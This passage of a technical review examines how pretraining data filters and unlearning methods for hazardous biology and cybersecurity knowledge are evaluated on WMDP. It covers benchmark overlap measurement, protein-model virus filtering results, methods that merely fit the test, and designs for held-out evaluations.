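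Hazard filtering involves few trials, which puts it much closer to the harmless cases. Each trial requires pretraining a model, so a single team can rarely run more than a few at full size. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, reported separate results for their blocklist and for the version with a classifier, which lets readers allow for the choice between them. The standard error on the robust questions was about 1.6 points, so choosing the better-scoring of two equally good filters would overstate its effect by about 0.9 points on average, a tenth of the drop they found.

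Trials take less compute on small models, and a team that uses them to test dozens of thresholds could increase the selection effect. The field as a whole runs even more trials. Filtering and unlearning researchers both use WMDP, and journals and readers tend to notice the methods with the best scores. Suppose that twenty teams each tested five equally good filters on the 868 robust questions, and only the best of the hundred results became well known. If the errors were independent, that filter's effect would be overstated by 2.51 × 1.6, or about 4 points. The real overstatement would be smaller, because every team would use the same questions and the errors would be partly correlated.

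The evidence from image tests and Kaggle makes it unlikely that this sort of luck explains most of the benefit filters have shown. It is much weaker evidence that filters aren't overfitted to the benchmark's topics. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original mix of images, and Kaggle normally draws its public and private examples from the same pool, so neither comparison would detect a method that worked only on the kinds of example in the original test.

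The difference matters more for filters than for image classifiers. A researcher who wants a higher ImageNet score usually has to build a model that recognises images better. A filter developer can lower a model's WMDP score by removing from its training data just the few topics the questions cover. If researchers keep whichever filters score best on WMDP, they will tend to accumulate filters that do this, even if nobody intends it.

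## Measuring the overlap between a filter and its test

A developer who suspects that a filter fits its benchmark too closely can try to measure how much the two overlap. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of the benchmark's questions that the filter's seed documents answer. Coverage is hard to estimate because searching for a question's wording misses documents that answer it in other words and turns up documents that use the same words but don't answer it.

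### Source records

Overlap is easiest to measure when each question has a record of its source. Many cybersecurity questions refer to a public vulnerability by its catalogue number, so anyone can search another collection for that number. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) did this in *MiST* to keep test material out of the training data for their security language models. They removed the vulnerability records behind two of their tests, and any code records that shared a bug fix with a third.

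WMDP has no such public record, but one would allow a comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter on only 62% of the forget papers. If the filtered model did worse on questions from those papers than on equally hard questions from the other forget papers, the filter would have picked up details of individual papers. Equal results would rule that out, but the filter could still be overfitted to the benchmark's topics.

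### Shared word sequences

Without source records, developers usually search the training data for word sequences that also appear in the test. This is the standard method of decontamination, which means removing test questions from training data. Ovadia and colleagues lowercased all the text, stripped the punctuation and listed every run of 13 consecutive words in their tests, about 467,000 runs. They deleted any training sample that contained even one of these runs. The procedure removed about 3.78% of the samples.

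The method detects little besides copying. A question with 12 words or fewer contains no run of 13 words, so it can't match anything. Changing one word in every 13 hides a copied passage. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledged that their filter may miss paraphrased test content, and that security tests and training sources often discuss the same public vulnerabilities.

Standard methods for detecting overlap can miss most of it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. Matching 13-word runs caught 6.09% of the confirmed cases for one programming benchmark and 0.10% for another. Together, all the standard methods they tried caught 10.87% and 0.57%. The rates might be higher for biology,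 where a question and its source paper share technical terms, but these methods would still miss a reworded question.

Training data can also pass this check when a developer has openly built the filter from the benchmarks. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) built a filter to select good training text and so raise scores. They compared about a million web documents with the training questions of nine benchmarks and trained a classifier to recognise the most similar tenth. They kept a document if this classifier or an older one approved it, then tested their models on the same nine benchmarks. A search for shared word sequences flagged only 243 of about 62 million documents. This is good evidence that the models hadn't seen the test questions, but it doesn't measure how much the benchmarks had shaped the choice of documents.

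The search is just as uninformative about a blocklist made from virology papers, because the blocklist removes virology papers whether or not they share a sentence with the test.

### Shared answer keywords

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, used a looser check on WMDP. They were developing an unlearning method and wanted to know whether the forget corpus contains the knowledge that the questions test. They took the words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, left out common words, and looked for any of them anywhere in the corpus:

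| | Questions | Word from the question found | Word from the correct answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

The question words are useless because nearly every question matches. The answer words are better, but a match can still be a coincidence. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences. In one, "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory. In another, the question used "address" for a location in a program's memory, while the document used it for a network device.

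The fifth document and its question did overlap in knowledge, but indirectly. The question asked about a command in a security-testing tool, and the document showed the same command with a different setting. None of the five documents directly answered its question.

From this, Hu and colleagues estimated that the corpus teaches roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and a sample of five is too small to support either figure. The five were also the first in the file, so they may be unusually alike. Even in a random sample of five, one real match would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% at 95% confidence, which would put coverage anywhere from 0.2% to 33%. If they had read 100 random matches and found 20 real ones, the range for coverage would have narrowed to between 6% and 13%.

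The 46.1% figure is not a true upper limit, although Hu and colleagues describe it as one, because an answer made up of short words or numbers can't match and a document may state the answer in different words.

Even so, the result is evidence against strong overlap in cybersecurity, and the contents of the questions and documents make it more believable. In the original release, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (49%) tested whether a model could interpret program code or network traffic. These questions require skill, and few documents will contain the answers. In addition, many documents in WMDP's cybersecurity collections contain at most three meaningful sentences, surrounded by text from GitHub's page layout, according to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026).

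A filter built from that corpus would therefore have little direct advantage on most of the cybersecurity questions. It could still cover the same broad topics, since Li and colleagues collected the documents by searching for related terms.

Hu and colleagues did not inspect any biology matches, so nobody knows how many are accidental. The size of the biology corpus alone could explain much of the high match rate. A word that appears by chance in one document out of 2,000 has a 39% probability of appearing in at least one of the roughly 1,000 cybersecurity documents, and is almost certain to appear in at least one of the 24,453 biology papers. The better evidence of overlap in biology is that the corpus includes papers the experts used to write the questions.

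Requiring words from the question and the answer to appear in the same document would remove many accidental matches. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested this on trivia-style questions. The number of documents that mentioned only the question's subject, or only its answer, predicted a model's accuracy fairly well overall, but did not predict it for facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Many WMDP questions probably concern facts that are about as rare.

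Multiple-choice questions are harder to reduce to a pair of terms, because they may involve several named things or none. *Rewriting History* (2025) therefore used search methods that rank whole documents by their relevance to the question.

### Similarity of meaning and expert judgement

One such method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

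similarity(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (|x| |y|)

It equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Similarity is good for finding training examples that might overlap with a test question, but it is a poor way to confirm that they do. Spiesberger and colleagues checked a sample of the most similar pairs of training examples and test questions. Almost none of the training examples near the bottom of that group taught the solution, compared with between 60% and 85% of those above a similarity of 0.8. Checking only the closest match can also miss overlap. For one benchmark, the top match taught the solution to 28.4% of the problems, but at least one of the top 100 did so for 75.9%.

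Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge the candidates and compared its judgments with their own on 190 pairs. The model recognised at least 96% of the clearest matches but missed up to 30% of a looser kind. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. Each question has 100 candidates, so a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would produce at least one false match for 99.6% of questions if the errors were independent. The researchers reduced this problem by having a stronger model recheck every match.

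For WMDP, experts should make the final judgement, because deciding whether a virology paper answers a question takes knowledge of virology. They would only need to check a random sample of 200 questions. An embedding model could find the closest forget papers for each question, and two experts could decide whether any of them contained the answer. This would estimate coverage to within about 7 percentage points, not counting any error from answers the search missed.

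Even perfect coverage figures wouldn't measure how much the overlap affected the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment on 50 facts for which annotators had marked the supporting documents. Removing all of those documents and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on the facts by only 9 points. Removing the documents picked by a standard keyword search, which included 76% of the marked ones, lowered it by 15 points. Removing documents chosen by methods that estimate each document's influence on the model lowered it even further, but also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind. Some of the influential documents taught the model the general pattern of an answer rather than the particular fact.

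The filter may therefore remove a question's answer from the training data even if no seed document contains it, or leave the answer in even if one does. Measuring the effect of the overlap requires the trained models as well as the documents.

### Plotting the drop against similarity

One way to do this is to check whether the filtered model lost the most accuracy on the questions closest to the filter's seed documents. For each question i, a researcher would calculate s_i, its average similarity to the five closest seed documents. The researcher would then give the question to both models and record the drop:

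d_i = u_i − f_i

Here u_i and f_i are the probabilities that the unfiltered and filtered models assign to the correct answer. The last step is to sort the questions into bands by similarity and plot the average drop in each band.

Nobody appears to have published such a plot for a pretraining filter, but Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) published a similar one for unlearning in *RippleBench*. They turned WMDP's biology questions into 584 topics, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write 352,961 questions from the articles. They plotted the accuracy of eight unlearned models against similarity to the original topics. The original model did about equally well at every distance, while the unlearned models generally did worst near the original topics and better further away.

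Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearned models lost much less accuracy on the nearest neighbours of WMDP's questions than on the questions themselves. They concluded that the unlearning methods suppress particular wording more than the underlying concepts. Part of the gap could have another cause, since experts wrote WMDP's questions from research literature and a language model wrote the neighbours from an encyclopedia. Their plot also shows distance from the benchmark's topics, but testing a filter for overlap requires distance from the documents used to build the filter.

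#### Reading the plot

The line could look steep simply because some questions were easier to begin with. The invented results below show accuracy before and after filtering, with the share of the margin over guessing that remains:

| | Low similarity | Medium similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 55% → 40% (50% left) | 55% → 40% (50% left) | 55% → 40% (50% left) |
| Steep line from overlap | 55% → 52% (90% left) | 55% → 40% (50% left) | 55% → 28% (10% left) |
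| Steep line from difficulty | 35% → 30% (50% left) | 55% → 40% (50% left) | 75% → 50% (50% left) |

If the bands are equal in size, overall accuracy falls from 55% to 40% in all three cases, so the benchmark score can't be used to distinguish them.

In the first case, the filter worked equally well on questions near the seed documents and far from them. This is some evidence that its effect extends beyond questions similar to the seed documents, but only over the range of similarity the test covers. If every question closely resembles the seed documents, as may be true of WMDP's biology questions, the plot can't be used to judge how well the filter works on distant ones.

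In the second case, the filter removed nearly everything close to its seed documents and hardly anything further away. The overall score would then understate what the model knows about hazardous topics that the seed documents don't cover. This interpretation holds only if the distant questions are about as hazardous as the close ones. If they are mostly harmless biology, a steep line means the filter is working as intended.

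In the third case, the drop grows from 5 points to 25 only because the unfiltered model answered more questions correctly in the high-similarity band. This could easily happen because a heavily studied subject has more papers in the seed collection and more text on the web for a model to train on. The share of the margin that remains is the same in every band, so this case shows no sign of overfitting.

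A regression can make the same correction without dividing the questions into bands:

f_i = α + β s_i + γ u_i + error

The coefficient β measures how the filtered model's performance changes with similarity among questions that were equally hard for the unfiltered model. It is negative in the second case and zero in the other two.

Keeping only the questions that the unfiltered model got right biases the comparison, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. If neither model knows the answers to a set of four-option questions, the filtered model will get only a quarter of the lucky ones right, so accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 25% even though the filter removed nothing. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers on harder questions, so if the distant questions are harder, this selection exaggerates the drop there and can hide a real slope. Averaging u_i over several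 unfiltered models would make the correction for difficulty more reliable.

Outsiders could draw this plot for *Deep Ignorance* without training a model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, and the Center for AI Safety lists the questions and the forget corpus on Hugging Face. The main obstacle is noise. Dividing the 868 robust biology questions into three bands leaves about 289 in each. If the researcher only counts right and wrong answers and the errors are independent, the drops in the top and bottom bands would have to differ by about 11 points to stand out from chance. The blocklist lowered accuracy on those questions by less than 8 points on average, so only a strong slope would be visible. Using the probability the model assigns to each correct answer, as proposed here, should reduce the noise, because that probability can fall well before the model's answer changes.

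## Whether removal reaches knowledge the filter did not target

Hazardous knowledge extends well beyond any benchmark's questions. If removing knowledge of one topic also weakens a model on neighbouring topics, a low score on the tested topics is a fair guide to the rest. Otherwise, the score reflects little more than what the developer removed. To find out, researchers have to test models on material that the filter left in or that the benchmark's makers kept back. One group has done this for pretraining filters, using models of proteins. For models of text, much of the evidence comes from unlearning, whose effects may spread differently from those of filtering.

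### WMDP's withheld questions

While building WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. They later gave these questions to Zephyr-7B and a copy altered with RMU. Each model scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, so RMU lowered both scores by a similar amount. From this they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

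The result supports the assumption underlying the benchmark that a model which loses publishable knowledge also loses the more dangerous knowledge close to it. It is much weaker evidence about other topics, because the same team wrote both question sets by the same process and from the same threat models. A hazardous topic missing from those threat models would be missing from both sets. The withheld set is also small, at 122 questions. Each accuracy on it has a standard error of about 4 points, so the comparison could miss a difference of about 12 points between the true drops on the two sets.

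The check didn't involve a filter either. Unlearning can spread a long way, as other results from Li and colleagues show. With CUT, the predecessor of RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, although nobody had meant to remove introductory virology. Its accuracy on college biology hardly changed. They also used CUT to remove three harmless subjects and tested a neighbour of each:

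| Subject removed | Accuracy on that subject | Neighbouring subject | Accuracy on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |

Removing law destroyed most of the model's demonstrable knowledge of jurisprudence, while removing physics barely affected its mathematics. If filters behaved the same way, a model with a low WMDP score would often have lost knowledge of neighbouring topics too.

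There is good reason to doubt that filtering affects untargeted knowledge the way unlearning methods such as RMU and CUT do. Those methods disrupt a model's internal activity when it processes text like the forget corpus, so they can spoil its answers about anything that looks similar. A filter only withholds documents, and the model still learns from all the others.

Text filters can harm neighbouring subjects too, but the cause is hard to identify. The medical filter that Glarou and Jaggi tested also made a model worse at biology, but many of the documents it removed weren't medical. The model may have got worse because the filter deleted biology documents, rather than because knowing less medicine made biology harder to learn. Testing the released *Deep Ignorance* models on biology questions written without using WMDP would give more direct evidence about hazardous text. It would still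 be hard to tell which explanation was right, because O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Researchers can control exactly what a filter removes from protein data. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acids. A protein language model trains on these chains much as a text model trains on sentences, by predicting hidden amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 49.5 million sequences.

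Public databases record which organism each protein comes from and which hosts each virus infects. Maiwald and colleagues used these records to define four filters, each of which removes everything the narrower ones do:

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families with a member that infects humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
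| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The study therefore avoids two problems of text filters. It used no classifier, which might have confused one subject with another, and its filters missed few if any of their targets, so repeated copies of the same material can't explain what the models still knew.

Maiwald and colleagues held back 5,161 viral sequences and 3,000 non-viral sequences for testing. They sorted the viral sequences into five rings, with the outermost ring holding viruses that infect bacteria and the centre holding influenza A. They removed close matches to the test sequences from the training data.

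Their main measure was loss in nats, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the hidden amino acid. A model that gives all 20 amino acids equal probability has a loss of about 3.0. A rise of 0.1 means the probability of the correct amino acid has fallen by about a tenth.

#### Viruses that the narrow filters left in

The two narrowest filters left many viruses in the training data, so Maiwald and colleagues could test whether filtering also harmed performance on the viruses that remained. In models with 650 million parameters, they compared the loss for each virus family with and without filtering. The loss rose mainly for the families that the filter had removed. Families that remained in the data were largely unaffected, and the biggest apparent exceptions had too few test sequences for their averages to be reliable.

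The overall averages are consistent with this. Removing all viruses raised the average loss on viral sequences by 0.125 nats, of which the human-infecting families accounted for 0.109. Removing only the human-infecting families raised the average by 0.102. Other viruses can account for little of that increase, unless the narrow filter raised loss on the human-infecting families noticeably less than the broad filter did.

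Maiwald and colleagues concluded that the models depended on data from a virus family to predict it well, and did not readily generalise from other families. They noted that restricting access to data on particular pathogens might therefore have little effect on what models learn about other pathogens.

If text behaves the same way, a filter that matches its benchmark's topics will leave knowledge of neighbouring topics nearly intact. The worked example of the uneven filter is based on this assumption.

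#### What neighbours teach about a removed topic

The protein results also show some transfer in the other direction, from the data left in to the topic taken out. The middle column below gives the rise in loss from removing all viruses. The last column compares the widest filter with the narrowest, again for models with 650 million parameters:

| Test sequences | Number | Rise from removing all viruses | Extra loss with the widest filter, compared with the narrowest |
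|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 0.068 |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Human-infecting families, excluding the next two rows | 1,461 | 0.361 | 0.098 |
| Pathogens on biosecurity control lists | 493 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The widest and narrowest filters both removed everything in the last three rows, but the widest left models clearly worse at predicting proteins from the human-infecting families, with an extra loss of 0.098. The difference must come from the related sequences that only the widest filter removed. A model that never saw these families could still learn something about them from related sequences.

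Removing similar proteins from other organisms also raised the loss on viral proteins, particularly in large models. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses raised the viral loss by 0.173, and removing the similar proteins as well raised it by a further 0.086, about half as much again. The loss on other proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's at every size, so on this measure the extra removal did almost no unwanted damage, but it required deleting over five times as many sequences.

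This suggests that a text filter meant to remove a subject thoroughly should also remove some of the general material around it, because that material may teach part of what the filter deleted. However, useful biology documents are probably harder to spare than a few million protein sequences out of 50 million.

#### What the average conceals

A filter can remove several topics completely and still affect them very differently. Removing all viruses raised the loss by 0.361 nats in the main group of human-infecting families but by only 0.008 nats for influenza A. The main group made up 28% of the viral test sequences and accounted for 82% of the total rise. Without it, the average rise would have been 0.032 nats instead of 0.125.

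Most of the effect came from one viral family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the largest model, Retroviridae accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise among families with at least 20 test sequences. The next largest contributor, Picornaviridae, accounted for less than 7%.

Maiwald and colleagues attribute this partly to how well the models predicted each family without filtering, because filtering can't remove skill that a model wouldn't have acquired anyway. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 on retroviruses and 1.64 on its next-best family, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 19% for the right amino acid. Across 30 groups of viruses, those with a lower loss without filtering tended to have a larger rise with it, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 in the two largest models. They measured the unfiltered loss and the rise on separate halves of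 each group's sequences, so that a few unusual sequences couldn't produce the correlation by affecting both. This correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The effect also grew with model size, which fits the same explanation. Removing all viruses raised the average viral loss by 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 nats at 3 billion. Larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses, so the filter had more learning to prevent.

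A small drop in score on a neighbouring topic may mean that knowledge of it survived the filter, or that the unfiltered model had little knowledge of it to begin with. To judge how far a filter reaches, developers therefore need the unfiltered model's score on each topic they compare. If that score is low, the topic can't show much about whether the filter removed knowledge of it. The earlier formula for the error avoided this problem by assuming that the unfiltered model has equal knowledge of every topic.

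A test of practical prediction was just as uneven. ProteinGym is a collection of laboratory experiments that measured how mutations affect proteins. Maiwald and colleagues had the models rank the mutations and calculated the rank correlation with the laboratory results, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For the largest model, removing all viruses lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124:

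| Virus family | Experiments | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae, which includes influenza | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All others together | 8 | about −0.09 |
| All viral experiments | 31 | −0.124 |

The filter removed all of these families. A benchmark using only the retrovirus experiments would have shown almost three times the average effect, and one using only the influenza family's experiments would have shown almost none. Retroviruses were the only family with enough data to be confident of a drop. The 95% confidence interval for Flaviviridae is wide, from −0.614 to +0.025, because it is based on three experiments.

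Baseline performance may explain this result too, since the same family leads in both tests, but Maiwald and colleagues established the correlation only for loss.

In the two largest models, filtering also damaged predictions of a viral protein's fitness (roughly, how well it works) more than predictions of its stability. The models may be able to learn about stability from proteins of all kinds. The comparison is tentative because only six of the viral experiments measured stability, and they covered different proteins from the fitness experiments.

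How much a broad filter seems to add depends on the test. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised loss on viral sequences by 0.102 and the widest by 0.161, so the narrow filter had 63% of the wide one's effect. In a test of predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, the narrowest filter lowered precision on viral proteins by 0.41 percentage points and the widest by 3.60, so the narrow filter had only 11% of the effect. A developer who ran only the first test might well have decided that the narrow filter was nearly good enough. Part of the reason for the difference may be that 43% of the viral sequences in the loss test came from the human-infecting families, which the narrow filter targets, while the folding test used viral proteins with known structures.

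Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A bigger uncertainty is how far the results apply to text. A document about one virus often describes others, along with methods that apply to many, so deleting it also removes that information. This would make filtering remove more untargeted knowledge from a language model than from a protein model. But a language model can also infer some facts it never read from those it keeps, which would reduce the loss. The protein results can't show which effect is larger.

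### Unlearning methods fitted to the test

An unlearning method can do well on a benchmark without removing any knowledge, and several have come close to doing so. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 31% used WMDP or another benchmark, TOFU, and some relied on WMDP alone.

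TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, some of whom the model is supposed to forget. Thaker and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched each question and answer for those authors' names and replaced any match with a refusal. It blocked every question about them in two versions of the test and 99.7% in the third, although the model itself had forgotten nothing. The model still answered all the questions about the other authors correctly. The program would fail whenever someone referred to an author without using the full name, as happened with the one question it missed.

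ECO, a more sophisticated method, had a similar problem on WMDP. It uses a classifier to detect hazardous questions and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. In the version that Thaker and colleagues examined, the classifier was trained on the test questions instead of the forget corpus. The testing software adds a line naming the subject before each question, and the harmless subjects usually had "college" in their names. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the added line, it classified only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

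Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier of their own. When they used WMDP's corpora, it did no better than chance at recognising the test questions, probably because scientific articles look so different from exam questions. They then trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half:

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology |
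|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 52.4% | 68.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| Classifier | 31.7% | 39.8% | 49.4% | 69.4% |

RMU and the classifier score almost the same on WMDP biology but differ by more than 23 points on virology. Much of that gap follows from the design, because the classifier's training examples marked MMLU questions as harmless. The model behind the classifier still had all its hazardous knowledge, so the WMDP score didn't distinguish a method whose effects extend to virology from one that only recognises WMDP questions. Testing on the other half of the questions didn't reveal the problem, because both halves have the same format and cover the same topics.

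RMU's wider reach doesn't necessarily mean that it removed more knowledge. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget corpus. The right answer was still listed, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. With RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across all MMLU subjects, so a single term was enough to disrupt answers the model could otherwise give. This supports Rinberg and colleagues' conclusion from *RippleBench* that unlearning suppresses particular wording more than the ideas behind it.

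Pretraining filters can't fail in quite these ways, because they run before the model is trained and so can't detect an exam format or block an answer. But Thaker and colleagues traced the failures partly to defining the knowledge to remove only through the test, a problem that filters share. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, targeted performance on WMDP's biology questions.

### Removal text written from the test questions

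Some newer unlearning methods derive their removal text directly from the benchmark. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) uses 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write short sentences stating the fact behind each question and trained the model to forget three sentences per question. They then scored the model on questions these sentences covered.

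*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes the same approach. It used three removal texts per question, which came to 567 texts for 189 biology questions and 894 for 298 cybersecurity questions. The evaluation used 95 of these biology questions and 149 of the cybersecurity ones. The paper calls the evaluation questions held out, but judging by these counts, the removal texts covered them too. The term may refer to the separate text used to try to restore the knowledge, which did exclude them.

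Sondej and Yang wrote new text because they considered the existing corpora mostly harmless material and found that leaving out unnecessary words greatly reduced the damage to the rest of the model. They wanted to know whether a method can erase chosen facts so thoroughly that further training on related facts doesn't bring them back, so the removal text had to contain the facts in the test.

Both methods also try to stop the removal from spreading. When Sondej and Yang used ordinary unlearning to make a small model forget that Paris is the capital of France, it disrupted the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. They measured this by comparing the weight changes needed to forget each fact. Most of the change affected features that the two facts share, such as the general idea of a capital. Their method first identifies features common to many texts and excludes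 them from the change, so that it affects only what is specific to each fact.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues found the same overlap in hazardous biology. They took one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and identified the 50 directions along which its activity varied most while the model processed the removal text. Those directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on ordinary biology text. Some corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA". Their method largely avoids changing the model along the most prominent directions.

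The better such a method works, the worse its WMDP score is as a measure of what the model knows about neighbouring hazards. A model can lose the facts behind 95 questions and keep nearly everything else about the same subjects, which is the method's aim. Sondej and Yang acknowledged that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts.

Even a targeted fact may survive in another form. By the same measure, forgetting the English sentence about Paris carried over about half as strongly to its German and Spanish translations, 16% as strongly to the Russian one and 4% as strongly to the Portuguese one.

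The equivalent filter would delete only documents that state the answers to WMDP questions. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* are much broader because they delete whole papers, and a virology paper contains many facts besides the one that became a question. They therefore probably affect knowledge beyond WMDP mostly by deleting related facts directly.

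## Designing tests that are independent of the filter

A held-out hazard evaluation is a test whose content played no part in building or tuning the filter. Developers can hold content back at several levels, and each level reveals different errors:

| What the developer holds back | Errors this can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the questions | Luck in choosing among filters | Fit to the benchmark's papers, topics and style |
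| Questions from papers that played no part in the filter | Fit to the details of particular papers | Fit to the benchmark's topics and style |
| A whole topic, with its papers and questions | Failure to reach topics missing from the seed documents | Gaps in areas the benchmark's authors never considered |
| A separate test by other authors | Fit to one team's topics, sources and style | Assumptions about danger that both teams share |
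| A sealed test run by an outside body | Tuning to the test, deliberate or not | Narrow or faulty questions, since few people can inspect them |

Keeping test questions secret doesn't guarantee that they are independent of the filter. WMDP's 122 private biology questions, for example, came from the same threat models as the public ones. A public test written by an unrelated team can be fully independent of a filter the first time a developer uses it.

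A random split takes almost no effort but corrects only for luck. Outsiders can't split WMDP by source paper without source records. Splitting by topic needs no private information and addresses the main concern about hazard filters, but it requires training new models.

### Leaving out one topic at a time

WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories, so a researcher could build six filters, each built without the papers from one category. Nobody appears to have done this for text. Maiwald and colleagues' study of protein models comes closest, but every filter in it removed the virus families that infect humans. The study therefore couldn't test whether removing only the surrounding viruses would also weaken a model on those families.

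For *Deep Ignorance*, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Sort the 24,453 forget papers into the six categories, allowing a paper to belong to several.
2. Set aside every paper that belongs even partly to the category being left out. These papers must not go into the harmless group, because the filter would then learn to let them through.
3. Rebuild the blocklist from the remaining papers, including its cutoff, and filter the training data with it.
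4. Train a model in the same way as the released ones and test it on the left-out category.

The blocklist-only filter is the easiest to use because it has no classifier to retrain. A classifier would also need new labels for its web pages, since the existing labels cover all six categories.

Before training a language model, the researcher can run each reduced blocklist over the papers left out when it was built and count how many it flags. If it still flags 97% of them, the filter hardly depends on having seen that category, but if it flags only 40%, it is worth training a model to measure how much knowledge gets through. The count can't replace the training run, because it covers only scientific papers, while a model also learns from web pages with other wording.

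#### Training runs and cost

The full design needs eight models: one unfiltered, one with the complete filter, and six that each leave one category out of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues have released the first two, so six remain to be trained. They reported about 15,600 GPU-hours for each run, or five days on 128 H100 chips. Maiwald and colleagues used a price of $4 an hour for the same chip, and at that price six runs would cost about $375,000. The compute contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000.

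A seventh run, using a control filter built without a random sixth of the papers, would be worth the money. Removing a category's papers also shortens the blocklist, which could weaken it on every topic, and makes the 40% exclusivity rule harder to pass, because forget papers become a smaller share of the collection. The control would show how much of any change comes from having fewer papers rather than from missing a topic.

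One of two cheaper versions repeats only the annealing stage, starting from a model that O'Brien and colleagues released after pretraining on filtered text but before annealing. Six repeats would cost about $34,000. If the left-out topic came back during annealing, the reduced filter must have missed it. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, since annealing is only a small part of training.

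The other option is to train smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models had about a billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 180 times less computation than a run in *Deep Ignorance*. Accuracy can stay near chance in models this small, so Glarou and Jaggi instead measured the probability of the correct answer's text. Removing medical documents clearly affected this probability at every size, even at 113 million parameters. The effect of removing hazardous biology would be harder to detect, because educational web pages contain much less hazardous biology than medicine.

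#### Questions and statistical error

Li and colleagues gave category counts for the first release, which had 1,520 biology questions. The table scales them down to the current 1,273 questions and to the 868 robust ones, assuming that every category shrank in proportion. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two models on the robust questions, if their errors are independent:

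| Category | First release | Current set (estimate) | Robust questions (estimate) | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral vector research | 345 | 289 | 197 | 4.9 |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | 281 | 235 | 160 | 5.4 |
| Dual-use virology | 240 | 201 | 137 | 5.8 |
| Expanding access | 152 | 127 | 87 | 7.3 |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics and easy editing | 502 together | 420 together | 287 together | About 5.7 each |

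These errors are too large to support conclusions about a single category. Two models would have to differ by roughly 10 to 14 points on one category for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, but the complete blocklist lowered accuracy on the robust questions by 7.6 points.

Pooling the categories solves much of the problem by reducing the standard error to about 2.3 points. The researcher takes each question's result from the model whose filter left out that question's category, then compares the total across all 868 results with the complete filter's score.

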